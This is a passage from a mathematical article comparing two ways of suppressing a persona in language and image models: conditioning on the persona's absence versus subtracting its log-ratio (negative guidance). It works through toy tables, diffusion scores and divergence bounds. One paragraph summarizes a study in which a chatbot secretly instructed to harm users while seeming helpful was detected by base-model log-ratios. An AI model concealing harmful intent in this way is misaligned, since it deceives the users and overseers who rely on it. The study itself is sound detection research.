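# Subtracting a persona's log-ratio compared with conditioning on the persona's absence

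## Personas as parts of a model's output distribution

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other data at random, with some outputs more likely than others. Its base distribution, written p(x), gives the probability of each output x when nobody steers the model. Much of the model's output reads like the work of a particular kind of character, such as a patient teacher, a forum troll or the villain of a story. Such a character, or a single attribute such as sarcasm, is called a persona. People who build and use these models often want to keep one persona out of the output without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

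Suppose a novelist is writing with a language model and wants no more lines in the villain's voice. One way to remove the villain is to sample only from the other characters, who then speak in the same proportions as before. Another is to move away from whatever the villain would say, making a line rarer the more he favours it and more common the more he avoids it. Both methods suppress his threats, but they affect other lines differently. For example, a line that the villain would almost never speak, and that the others speak only now and then, stays uncommon under the first method but can become common under the second because he avoids it.

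The instructions "sample from everyone else" and "move away from the villain" describe different probability distributions. Exact negation carries out the first by conditioning the model on the persona's absence. Negative guidance carries out the second by subtracting a multiple of the persona's log-ratio from the model's log-probabilities. The log-ratio measures how much more likely the persona makes each output.

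### The mixture

"Everyone else" has a definite meaning only if the base distribution has parts, one of which belongs to the villain. Let P stand for "the persona is present", a hidden yes-or-no fact behind each output. Then

p(x) = π p(x|P) + (1−π) p(x|not P).

The persona distribution, p(x|P), is the distribution of outputs when the persona is present, and p(x|not P) is the distribution when it is absent. The weight π is the prior probability that the model is in the persona, before it has produced anything. Statisticians call a weighted sum like this a mixture. Sampling from it is equivalent to first choosing the persona (a villain, for example) with probability π or its absence otherwise, and then drawing the output from the corresponding distribution, though a reader sees only the output.

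*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal version of this decomposition. A language model learns from text from many sources, so one can write its distribution as a weighted sum with one component per source. Sorting the sources into an ill-behaved group and a well-behaved group, then adding up the weights within each and rescaling, leaves two components. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works inside. Any distribution can be split this way, and most can be split in many different ways. Whether a real model's outputs fall into parts that match recognisable characters is an empirical question.

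Several recent authors think that personas are, at least roughly, parts of a model's output distribution. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, to an author who must model the psychology of many characters to continue their stories. On their account, further training then picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, whom users meet in a chatbot. They credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how complete the account is.

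Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the mixture as an integral over the hidden states of possible speakers, including their emotions, beliefs and goals. They also tested whether real human replies are about as probable under a pretrained model as the model's own replies, which should hold if the model reproduces the whole population of human speakers. Pretrained models came close to this parity across five collections of conversations. Instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which are trained further to act as assistants, assigned high probability to their own replies and much lower probability to human ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models are no longer simple mixtures over human speakers. The test is more direct evidence of whether a model covers the population than of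 whether it is structured as a mixture, since a model could match the population without keeping track of who is speaking. Still, the results suggest that the mixture describes pretrained models better than instruction-tuned ones.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Given one line of output, how probable is it that the villain was behind it? That probability is the posterior, q(x) = p(P|x), and Bayes' rule supplies it. There are two ways to compute the probability that the persona is present and the output is x. One can start from the persona and get π p(x|P), or start from the output and get p(x) q(x). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(x) gives

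q(x) = π r(x), where r(x) = p(x|P)/p(x).

The likelihood ratio r(x) is the probability of output x under the persona divided by its probability under the base distribution. The arithmetic is easy to follow for a model with only three possible next lines and a villain persona whose prior is 0.2.

| Line | Probability if the villain speaks | Probability if someone else speaks | Base probability | Likelihood ratio r | Posterior q |
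|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Joke | 0.15 | 0.3375 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Apology | 0.05 | 0.6125 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The threat has base probability 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20. The villain contributes 0.16 of that, or four fifths, which matches π r = 0.2 × 4 = 0.80. The villain sometimes apologises, but other characters apologise so much more often that an apology is almost certainly not his.

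The same rule can be written in terms of odds. The posterior odds, q/(1−q), equal the prior odds, π/(1−π), multiplied by p(x|P)/p(x|not P). For the threat, prior odds of 0.25 times a ratio of 16 give posterior odds of 4. This ratio is easy to confuse with r(x), which divides by the probability of x under the whole base distribution, including the villain, instead of by p(x|not P).

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the logarithm of the odds form to predict how a real model gradually adopts a persona. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot model, up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona such as a psychopath, and then measured how often its next answer fitted too. They also pushed the model's internal activations towards the persona by varying amounts, which their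 equation treats as a change in the prior. For push sizes left out of the fitting, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98, averaged over five personas. The model's behaviour resembled Bayesian updating, but the fit needed each further example to count for less than the one before, which the standard rule would not call for if the examples were independent evidence.

### What two prompts supply

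In practice nobody hands over the columns of the table. A language model can, however, assign a probability to any given text after any given prompt. Score the same text twice, once after a prompt that asks for the persona and once after a neutral prompt, and subtract:

log r(x) = log p(x|P) − log p(x).

This difference is the log-ratio, which is about 1.39, −0.69 and −2.30 (in natural logarithms) for the three lines in the table. It is positive where the villain favours the line and negative where he avoids it. The method uses the prompted model to approximate the persona distribution, and the approximation may be good or bad.

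Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, shows how much information the subtraction can extract. He had a chatbot answer everyday dilemmas under a hidden instruction that gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully, and he filtered out any answer that looked suspicious. A pretrained model scored each answer twice, once after a short introduction describing an assistant that "secretly wants to inflict harm upon the user" and once after one describing an ordinary assistant. Summed over 30 answers, the log-ratio separated the secretly harmful chatbot from an uninstructed one with an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the chance that a random case from one group scores above a random case from the other, so 0.5 is guessing. When Amram asked models which instruction was behind the answers, GPT-4.1 reached 0.48 and the chatbot itself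 0.36.

A single answer provides far less evidence. One sensible reply about a lazy group member had a log-ratio of 0.7 in favour of "secretly harmful" over "secretly wants to be the user's friend", a factor of about two. For sequences of numbers, even 30 samples were not enough to distinguish those two intentions by log-ratio.

The log-ratio depends as much on the second prompt as on the first. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) told a larger chatbot model to be a pirate, a dragon, a librarian and so on, and compared the probability each persona gave its own writing with the probability the default Assistant gave the same writing. The log-ratio was large for the pirate and the dragon but close to zero for the librarian, whose writing was close to the Assistant's own. Subtracting the log-ratio therefore has little effect when the persona is close to the default.

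The two prompts give the ratio r(x) but not the prior π, so the last term of log q(x) = log r(x) + log π remains unknown. *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) states the same relation for image models, with the log-ratio equal to the log-posterior "up to a constant". Someone who knew only the villain's column and the base column of the table could suppose a prior of 0.05. The posteriors would then be 0.20, 0.025 and 0.005, a quarter of their former values, and the column for everyone else would change to make up the difference. The ratios do limit the prior, because a posterior cannot exceed 1 and so a ratio of 4 rules out any prior above 0.25. Within that limit, they rank the lines by how suspicious they are but don't determine how many the villain wrote.

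### Generating by tokens and by removing noise

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), "all" has probability 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and "the" then has probability 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum, and its log-ratio is likewise the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. A prompt is just more text at the start, so one model can supply both p(x) and p(x|P) with no extra training. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) attributes this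 to training on text windows of limited length.

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, works on the whole output at once. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fixed process gradually turns training images into pure noise and the model learns to reverse it. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and removes it over many small steps. Each step requires the score, the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x, which gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the log-probability fastest and how steep the rise is. The score is the model's guess at the clean image minus the noisy image, divided by the square of the noise level. If a pixel has value 3, the guess is 1 and the noise level is 2, the score for that pixel is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, so the pixel's value should decrease. The model never has to compute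 p(x). A text prompt changes the guess and hence the score. The prompted score minus the unprompted score is the gradient of the log-ratio, the counterpart of subtracting log-probabilities in a language model. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) adds that early in generation, when noise hides nearly everything, the posterior equals the prior, and it moves away from the prior only as the picture takes shape.

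### The two target distributions

Koulischer and colleagues set the two ways of avoiding a persona side by side. In the notation above, exact negation samples from

p(x|not P) = p(x)(1−q(x))/(1−π).

Negative guidance subtracts γ times the log-ratio, where the guidance strength γ is a positive constant that the user picks. Its target is proportional to

p(x)/q(x)^γ.

"Proportional" means that these weights need not sum to one. If their total, called the normaliser, is finite, dividing each weight by it turns the weights into probabilities.

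## Conditioning on the persona's absence

Anyone who knows the posterior q(x) can carry out exact negation by generating outputs from the base model and discarding each output x with probability q(x). The outputs that remain follow the distribution p(x|not P). With the villain's table, this means discarding four threats in five, one joke in ten and one apology in fifty.

### Deriving the formula

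The formula follows in the same way as the posterior did. The probability that the model produces x while the persona is absent equals both p(x)(1−q(x)) and (1−π) p(x|not P), and dividing by 1−π gives

p(x|not P) = p(x)(1−q(x))/(1−π).

The denominator is the share of outputs that are kept, which is 0.8 for the villain. The threat gets 0.20 × 0.20/0.8 = 0.05, the joke 0.30 × 0.90/0.8 = 0.3375 and the apology 0.50 × 0.98/0.8 = 0.6125. These are the table's probabilities for a line that someone else speaks.

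Since p(x)q(x) = π p(x|P), the formula becomes

p(x|not P) = (p(x) − π p(x|P))/(1−π).

This is the mixture equation solved for the non-persona component. Exact negation therefore subtracts probabilities, whereas negative guidance subtracts log-probabilities, which amounts to dividing probabilities. The subtraction removes the four fifths of the threat's probability that comes from the villain, but only 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 of the apology's 0.50. A line that the persona avoids loses almost no probability in the subtraction, and only the final division by 1−π raises its probability.

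Whether to subtract probabilities or their logarithms depends on how one assumes the unwanted part was combined with the rest. Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, make this point about the reverse problem, strengthening a prompt the user wants. In their analysis, ordinary guidance implicitly assumes that the model's prompted distribution is a product of powers of the true prompted distribution and the base distribution. They instead assume a weighted sum and subtract the base distribution's share. They consider the sum more realistic because it leaves some probability on images that do not fit the prompt at all. For personas, the sum follows from treating P as a hidden yes-or-no fact, so it needs no such argument.

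In *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tuned a copy of a language model to write toxic text and subtract its probabilities from the base model's. At each token they compute p + α(p − p_toxic), where α sets the strength. At a single token this is exact negation if α = π/(1−π), where π is the prior probability that the base model is in its toxic persona. Their preferred setting, α = 5, would then correspond to π = 5/6. At that strength the result is negative for every token that the toxic copy makes more than 1.2 times as likely as the base model does, and they set negative values to zero. A true mixture never produces a negative value, since π p(x|P) is one of the two parts that add up to p(x), so their subtraction is much stronger than conditioning would allow.

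It still worked well as a filter. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 11.5% for GPT2-large, an early language model. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose only from 25.5 to 27.5. Niu and colleagues report that subtracting probabilities worked better than subtracting logits (unnormalised log-probabilities) in their initial experiments.

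### Limits on the change

The weight 1−q(x) is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the persona certainly produced the output, and almost constant across outputs that the persona probably didn't produce. For example, two outputs with posteriors of 0.02 and 0.0002 have weights of 0.98 and 0.9998, so exact negation changes their relative frequency by about 2%. Negative guidance with γ = 1 would change it by a factor of 100.

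Because the weights never exceed 1, their total is always finite and equals 1−π. Koulischer and colleagues note this as an advantage over p(x)/q(x)^γ, whose total can be infinite. *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes* (2023) makes a similar comparison for combinations of two models. Its "contrast" operation, built from conditional distributions, always gives a valid distribution, while the older negation operation often does not.

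There is also a ceiling on how much any output can gain. The ratio of its new probability to its old one is

p(x|not P)/p(x) = (1−q(x))/(1−π) ≤ 1/(1−π).

The maximum gain is 1.25 for the villain, and the apology comes close at 1.225. For a persona with a prior of 1%, the maximum is about 1.01. An output gains probability only if q(x) is below π, which is equivalent to a likelihood ratio below 1.

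A similar limit holds for the distribution as a whole. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event, where an event is any set of outputs. For a finite set of outputs it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that have no outputs in common. To find the distance between the base distribution and exact negation, replace p(x) by the mixture:

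p(x) − p(x|not P) = π p(x|P) + (1−π) p(x|not P) − p(x|not P) = π (p(x|P) − p(x|not P)).

Taking absolute values, summing over all outputs and halving gives

TV(base, exact negation) = π × TV(p(x|P), p(x|not P)) ≤ π.

The inequality holds because no total variation distance exceeds 1. In the villain's table, the distance between his lines and everyone else's is 0.75, so removing him moves 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 of the probability. Removing a persona with a prior of 1% moves at most 1% of the probability, however strange the persona is. The inequality is a special case of a general fact about conditioning on a likely event. *Taylor Polynomial Estimator for Estimating Frequency Moments* (2015) proves that fact with the same decomposition.

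The proof assumes only that the persona is one part of the mixture, with weight π. If someone describes the wrong character, subtracting that character still moves at most π of the probability, provided that the subtraction leaves no output with a negative value. The probability of a single output can change by a much larger proportion. For example, if only the persona ever writes a certain threat, the probability of that threat falls to zero.

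Removing a 1% persona moves at most 1% of the probability, so an unmodified model is already within 1% of the target. Being this close to the target therefore doesn't show that the persona is gone. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) addresses this problem in machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget part of its data. It starts from a mixture of a distribution to retain and a distribution to forget, and aims to sample from the retained part, which is the same as exact negation. It measures a retain error and a forget error. The retain error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over outputs from the target, of the log of the target's probability divided by the estimate's. Since p(x) is at least (1−π) p(x|not P), an unmodified model has a retain error of at most −log(1−π), or about 0.01 for a 1% persona. The forget error therefore measures mismatch specifically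 where the forgotten distribution puts its weight.

### The posterior odds as a guidance strength

A diffusion model works with scores, so it needs exact negation in the form of a gradient. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to x. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log p(x|not P) = log p(x) + log(1−q(x)) − log(1−π).

The last term is constant and has no gradient. For the middle term, the chain rule gives ∇log(1−q) = −∇q/(1−q). Since ∇q = q ∇log q,

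∇log(1−q) = −(q/(1−q)) ∇log q.

The prior is a constant too, so ∇log q is the gradient of the log-ratio, the persona's score minus the base score. The score for exact negation is therefore

base score − (q/(1−q)) × (persona score − base score).

Negative guidance has the same form, with the constant γ in place of q/(1−q). Exact negation therefore subtracts the log-ratio with a strength equal to the persona's posterior odds, which change with x. This strength would be 4 at the threat's posterior, 0.11 at the joke's and 0.02 at the apology's. A constant strength of 1 matches it only where the persona is as probable as its absence.

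Tokens do not vary continuously, so text has no gradient, but the odds still describe how sensitive the weight is to the log-ratio. If the log-ratio of the threat rises by 0.01, the logarithm of its weight falls by about 0.04. The same rise for the apology lowers the logarithm of its weight by 0.0002.

Koulischer and colleagues derived this rule for diffusion models and used mixtures of bell curves to illustrate the effect of the odds. In a small example, the persona's outputs follow a bell curve centred at 2 and everyone else's follow one centred at −2, each with standard deviation 1 and a prior of one half. With a constant strength of 1, the push away from the persona is 0.001 at the persona's centre and 4 at the other centre. The push is weak near 2 because the posterior stays close to 1 there, so its logarithm has almost no slope. The posterior odds are about 3,000 at the persona's centre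 and 0.0003 at the other, so multiplying by them changes the push to 4 at the persona's centre and 0.001 at the other. Koulischer and colleagues warn against reading too much into such simple examples, since real images do not fall into a few well-separated clusters and negative prompts often work in practice.

In a one-dimensional test with the exact posterior, guiding the sampler away from the unwanted bell curve with odds weighting matched guiding it towards all the others. They match because the base score is an average of the persona's score, with weight q, and the score for its absence, with weight 1−q. Solving for the absence score gives the odds rule again.

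In *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same weight for "not" in a system that also handles "and" and "or". They also list its main practical weakness, which is that the odds magnify errors in the posterior that samplers have to estimate as they run. At a posterior of 0.98 the odds are 49, and at 0.99 they are 99, so an error of one percentage point here roughly doubles the weight. Capping the odds makes the sampler more stable, but it then no longer follows the exact rule.

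Their results suggest that this matters. On images of coloured digits, 96.5% of outputs obeyed a "not" request under the odds rule, compared with 99.5% with constant-strength guidance and 90.0% with no guidance. Perfect conditioning would give 100%, so the odds rule as implemented only approximated the formula. These percentages measure only whether the unwanted attribute is missing, so a method can score well while distorting everything else.

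### Powered exact negation

Even perfect conditioning leaves some outputs that look like the persona's. After exact negation one line in twenty is still a threat, because the other characters make threats too. A user who wants fewer threats from anyone needs a stronger setting. Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, provide one by raising the weight to a power λ ≥ 0, which gives a target proportional to

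p(x)(1−q(x))^λ.

This is powered exact negation. Koulischer and colleagues give the same target in a footnote, since they multiply the posterior odds by an adjustable constant. Powered exact negation affects the villain's three lines as follows.

| λ | Threat | Joke | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.3000 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.3375 | 0.6125 |
| 2 | 0.0109 | 0.3323 | 0.6567 |
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.2038 | 0.7962 |
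| 100 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

At λ = 0 the target is the base distribution, and at λ = 1 it is exact negation. Takagi and Sugiyama say that as λ grows, the target concentrates on outputs where the undesired condition is absent. More precisely, it concentrates on the outputs with the lowest posterior. If some outputs have a posterior of exactly zero, the limit is the base distribution restricted to those outputs. No line in the table has a posterior of zero, so the probability of the apology, which has the lowest posterior, approaches 1. The joke's probability rises at first and then falls almost to zero, even though the villain produces only one joke in ten.

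The power matters only when the posterior takes values between 0 and 1. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) also raises the probability of a wanted attribute to an adjustable power. One of its example attributes is "does not contain profanity", which a program could check against a list of banned words. That pass/fail check would make each weight 0 or 1, so every positive power would give the same distribution.

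The gradient of the logarithm of the new weight is −λ(q/(1−q)) ∇log q, so the guidance strength is now λ times the posterior odds. It still approaches zero for clean outputs, whatever λ is.

For any λ other than 1, the target is no longer the result of conditioning on the persona's absence. With λ = 3, the discarding procedure has three judges who each independently reject x with probability q(x), and the user keeps x only if all three accept it. Statisticians deliberately use the same method. *Particle Data Cloning for Complex Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) copies a data set k times and treats the copies as independent, which raises the likelihood to the power k. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) likewise interprets a powered likelihood as assuming a different number of observed labels. But each output has only one hidden fact behind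 it, and learning three times that the villain was absent is no more informative than learning it once, so the two extra judges add evidence that the user doesn't have.

There is still a limit on how much an output's probability can increase, but it is higher. The average of 1−q(x) over the base distribution is 1−π, and for λ ≥ 1 the average of a power is at least the power of the average. The normaliser is therefore at least (1−π)^λ, so no output's probability can increase by more than a factor of 1/(1−π)^λ. Takagi and Sugiyama set λ to 16 to keep Van Gogh's style out of paintings of a café at night. For a persona with a prior of 1%, that setting would raise the limit from 1.01 to about 1.17.

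## Subtracting the persona's log-ratio

Negative guidance needs only the log-ratio, which two prompts can supply, so the user doesn't have to know the prior.

### Deriving the target

The adjusted log-probability of an output is

log p(x) − γ log r(x).

Since r(x) = p(x|P)/p(x), taking the exponential turns this into the weight

p(x) r(x)^(−γ) = p(x)^(1+γ)/p(x|P)^γ.

To bring in the posterior, replace r(x) by q(x)/π:

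p(x) r(x)^(−γ) = π^γ p(x)/q(x)^γ.

The factor π^γ is the same for every output, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their total. The target is therefore proportional to p(x)/q(x)^γ, whatever the prior. With γ = 1, for example, lowering the villain's prior from 0.2 to 0.05 multiplies every p(x)/q(x) by 4 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For the villain's three lines, γ = 1 means dividing each base probability by its likelihood ratio. The weights are 0.20/4 = 0.05 for the threat, 0.30/0.5 = 0.6 for the joke and 0.50/0.1 = 5 for the apology. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5.65, gives probabilities of 0.009, 0.106 and 0.885. The joke loses almost two thirds of its probability, even though the villain jokes only half as often as the base model. This is because he apologises only a tenth as often, so the apology's probability rises and the other two fall.

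### Where the formula came from

The formula goes back to work on combining concepts in image models. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, defined "and", "or" and "not" for models that give each image a number called its energy, with low energy meaning high probability. Dividing one probability by another then amounts to subtracting energies, which is easy to do. To get an image with a wanted concept W and without an unwanted concept P, they sample in proportion to

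p(x|W)/p(x|P)^α.

They justify the formula briefly: "One choice is a distribution inversely proportional to the concept." They add that negation only makes sense relative to something else, since "the opposite of alive may be dead, but not inanimate". They report that without W, the weights have no finite total and the model produces chaotic textures. They do not derive the formula from a conditional probability or mention 1−q.

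They used a small power, α = 0.01, and it had a clear effect on simple rendered scenes. When they specified only an object's position, the object was in the right position 98% of the time and had a given colour 20% of the time. Adding "not this colour" reduced those rates to 87% and 10%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, brought the operator to diffusion models. They do start from a conditional probability, that of x given W and not P, and write it as proportional to

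p(x) p(W|x)/p(P|x).

This step does not follow from Bayes' rule. If W and P are independent given x, the factor for "not P" should be p(not P|x), which is 1−q(x), and the rules that Alesiani and colleagues derive for "and" and "not" give the same result. Following Du and colleagues, Liu and colleagues use 1/q(x) instead, and their appendix repeats the substitution without further argument. They warn that "the negation of a concept can be ill-defined", since the negation of "dark" could be "bright" or random noise, and they include W to keep the images realistic. Without W, their formula is p(x)/q(x), which is negative guidance with γ = 1. They later add an adjustable strength that multiplies the difference between scores.

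So neither derivation uses 1−q. The substitution of 1/q for 1−q is easy to overlook because both fall as q rises, so both discourage the persona. They differ most when q is small, because 1−q approaches 1 as q approaches 0, while 1/q grows without limit. A test that only checks attributes would not reveal this difference. When Liu and colleagues combined two facial attributes using "and" and "not", 92.7% of the images had both attributes right, but that figure doesn't measure whether the faces were otherwise typical.

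The formula is exactly right for finding what an image model treats as the opposite of a prompt. In *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*, Desai and Vasconcelos (2024) wanted the natural images that "least comply" with a prompt, so they sampled from p(x) multiplied by a power of p(x)/p(x|prompt). For a prompt about a woman in a black dress on a red carpet, wearing a ring, the model drew a white house with a garage and a lawn. They then used a description of the house as a negative prompt for the original request, which improved the picture of the woman. Conditioning on the absence of the woman would instead give an ordinary sample of everything else the model draws.

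### The normaliser

The weights p(x) r(x)^(−γ) sum to the average of r^(−γ) over outputs from the base distribution, written E_p[r^(−γ)]. In the villain's example, this sum is 5.65. Its logarithm is, up to a factor of γ, a named quantity in information theory.

For two distributions f and g, and a number α > 1 called the order, the Rényi divergence of f from g is

D_α(f‖g) = (1/(α−1)) log Σ f(x)^α/g(x)^(α−1),

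with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outputs. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let f be the base distribution, g the persona distribution and α = 1+γ. The sum is then Σ p(x)^(1+γ)/p(x|P)^γ, which is the normaliser, and the factor in front is 1/γ. Therefore

E_p[r^(−γ)] = exp(γ D), where D is the Rényi divergence of order 1+γ from p(x) to p(x|P).

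Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. The logarithm of the normaliser, γD, therefore grows at least in proportion to the guidance strength.

At γ = 1 the order is 2, and there is a simpler expression. The chi-square divergence of f from g is

χ²(f, g) = Σ (f(x) − g(x))²/g(x).

Expanding the square in the chi-square divergence of the base distribution f from the persona distribution g gives χ² = Σ f²/g − 2 + 1, so the normaliser Σ f²/g equals 1 + χ². The villain's threat contributes 0.45 to the divergence, the joke 0.15 and the apology 4.05. These add up to 4.65, which matches the normaliser of 5.65. The apology contributes the most because the villain is least likely to say it, and his small probability is in the denominator.

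If the base model can produce an output that the persona never does, that denominator is zero and both divergences are infinite. Van Erven and Harremoës give a minimal example: if f splits its probability equally between two outcomes and g puts all of its probability on the first, the divergence of f from g is infinite for every order above 1. With text, a single line that the base model could write but the villain never would makes the divergences infinite. Koulischer and colleagues point out that the formula fails with an ideal classifier, because it gives clearly innocent images a posterior of zero. A language model usually gives every token some probability, so the total is finite for texts of limited length. It can still be enormous, and a few outputs that the persona almost never writes can account for nearly all of it.

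The divergences can be infinite even when the persona gives every output some probability. This happens if the persona's probability falls towards zero too quickly in regions where the base model still gives some probability.

### Two bell curves

The two bell curves from the previous section show both problems. The persona's curve is N(2, 1), where N(m, v) is a bell curve with mean m and variance v. Exact negation returns everyone else's curve, N(−2, 1).

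For negative guidance with γ = 1, let A be the persona's curve and B the other. The base distribution is (A+B)/2, so the weight is

((A+B)/2)²/A = (A + 2B + B²/A)/4.

The first two terms are familiar curves. For the third, combine the exponents of B² and 1/A:

−(x+2)² + (x−2)²/2 = −(x+6)²/2 + 16.

This is the exponent of a bell curve centred at −6, plus 16, so B²/A equals e^16 times N(−6, 1). The target is a mixture of three curves with these relative weights:

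| Curve | Weight |
|---|---|
| N(−6, 1) | e^16, about 8.9 million |
| N(−2, 1) | 2 |
| N(2, 1) | 1 |

All but about three outputs in nine million come from the curve at −6. Half of them lie below −6, where only about one in 63,000 of the base model's outputs falls. Moving from −2 to −6 divides the base probability by e^8, or about 3,000, but it also divides the persona's posterior by e^16. The formula p(x)/q(x) applies both factors in full, so an output at −6 ends up about 3,000 times as probable as one at −2. Yet both outputs are almost certainly free of the persona, with posteriors of about 0.0003 at −2 and 0.00000000004 at −6.

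No constant strength γ both removes the persona and leaves the other curve in place, because a weaker setting moves the peak less but also removes less of the persona. The peak on the left sits at about −2 − 4γ. At γ = 0.1 that is −2.4, close to where it should be, but about 29% of outputs still fall above zero, on the persona's side. Exact negation leaves 2.3% there. Matching that takes a γ of about 0.35, which puts the peak near −3.4.

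Takagi and Sugiyama found the same trade-off in a larger experiment with mixtures of twelve bell curves in three dimensions. The sampler had to avoid three of the twelve curves. Guidance with a constant strength of 1 reduced the outputs' average posterior probability of belonging to an avoided curve from 0.253 to 0.018. But it increased their 2-Wasserstein distance from the correct distribution (how far the samples would have to move to match it) from 3.6 to 20.5, and the outputs gathered on a few of the nine permitted curves. At the same strength, guidance weighted by estimated posterior odds gave a probability of 0.052 and a distance of 1.6. These samplers work step by step and may not reach the target p(x)/q(x)^γ, so the results reflect the sampling method more than the formula.

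If the persona's curve is narrower, with variance v, the x² term in the exponent of B²/A has the coefficient 1/(2v) − 1, which is negative only if v is above 1/2. At v = 1/2 the x² terms cancel and leave a constant times e^(−8x), which grows without limit to the left. Below 1/2 the weight grows faster still. In both cases the total is infinite, so the result can't be normalised. For a general strength γ, the persona's variance must exceed γ/(1+γ), so stronger guidance requires a wider persona curve. Exact negation still gives N(−2, 1) at any v.

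The threshold is a case of a general condition. For single bell curves f and g, van Erven and Harremoës give a formula for the Rényi divergence of order α that holds if (1−α) times the variance of f plus α times the variance of g is positive. At order 2, the variance of g must be more than half that of f. *Floodgate* (2020) gives the matching condition for the chi-square divergence in any number of dimensions. *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups* (2026) describes the same problem in data privacy, where adding noise of unequal variance makes the divergence infinite at high orders, but only in one direction. Negative guidance uses the direction that can become infinite whenever the persona varies less than the rest of the model's output, as one would expect of a specific character.

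### The choice of baseline

The log-ratio compares the persona with a baseline, which so far has been the base distribution. One could also compare it with the persona's absence and subtract γ log(p(x|P)/p(x|not P)). By the odds form of Bayes' rule, this ratio is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, and the prior odds are constant. The target is then proportional to

p(x) ((1−q(x))/q(x))^γ.

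This is the earlier target multiplied by (1−q(x))^γ, the weight from powered exact negation. A third possibility is to subtract γ log p(x|P) with no baseline, which is Du and colleagues' formula with the base distribution as W. Since p(x|P) = p(x)q(x)/π, that target is proportional to p(x)^(1−γ)/q(x)^γ. At γ = 1 it is proportional to 1/q(x), so being likely under the base distribution no longer raises an output's weight.

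The three choices give these results at γ = 1.

| Baseline | Target | Threat | Joke | Apology | Two bell curves of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/q | 0.020 | 0.163 | 0.816 | Infinite total |
| Base distribution | p/q | 0.009 | 0.106 | 0.885 | Nearly all at −6, a trace at −2 and 2 |
| Persona's absence | p(1−q)/q | 0.002 | 0.099 | 0.899 | Nearly all at −6, a trace at −2 |

Replacing the base distribution with the one conditioned on the persona's absence makes the threat about five times rarer and hardly changes the other two lines, because 1−q is close to 1 except where the persona is likely. For the bell curves, it removes the persona's curve completely but doesn't remove the peak at −6, which comes from the factor 1/q that both targets share.

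*Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes* illustrates the case without a baseline. It divides a bell curve centred at −5/4 by a power of a narrower one centred at 5/4. With a power of 0.1, the result shifts moderately away from the unwanted curve. With 0.5, it concentrates at values below −3, but its integral is already infinite, so a plot can show only part of it. The paper also defines a "contrast" of two distributions, proportional to p₁²/(p₁+p₂). If p₂ is the persona and the base distribution is an equal mixture of the two, this is proportional to p(x)(1−q(x))², which is powered exact negation with λ = 2.

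The baseline can also be another character. If a user compares a villain prompt with a hero prompt, the subtraction favours lines typical of a hero over lines typical of anyone else. Desai and Vasconcelos similarly describe negative prompting for images using a ratio that compares a wanted prompt with an unwanted one. The result therefore depends on how well the model distinguishes them. If it assigns both about the same probability for the images in question, the ratio stays near 1 and the wanted prompt loses its influence too.

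## When the two give the same distribution

For some personas, exact negation and negative guidance produce identical distributions. Suppose a model can produce only two lines, a threat with base probability 0.2 and an apology with base probability 0.8, and the posterior probability of the villain is 0.9 given the threat and 0.1 given the apology. Exact negation gives the threat a weight of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the apology a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Negative guidance with γ = 1 gives them weights of 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 and 0.8/0.1 = 8. In both cases the apology's weight is 36 times the threat's, so the threat's normalized probability is 0.027.

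### The two-value theorem

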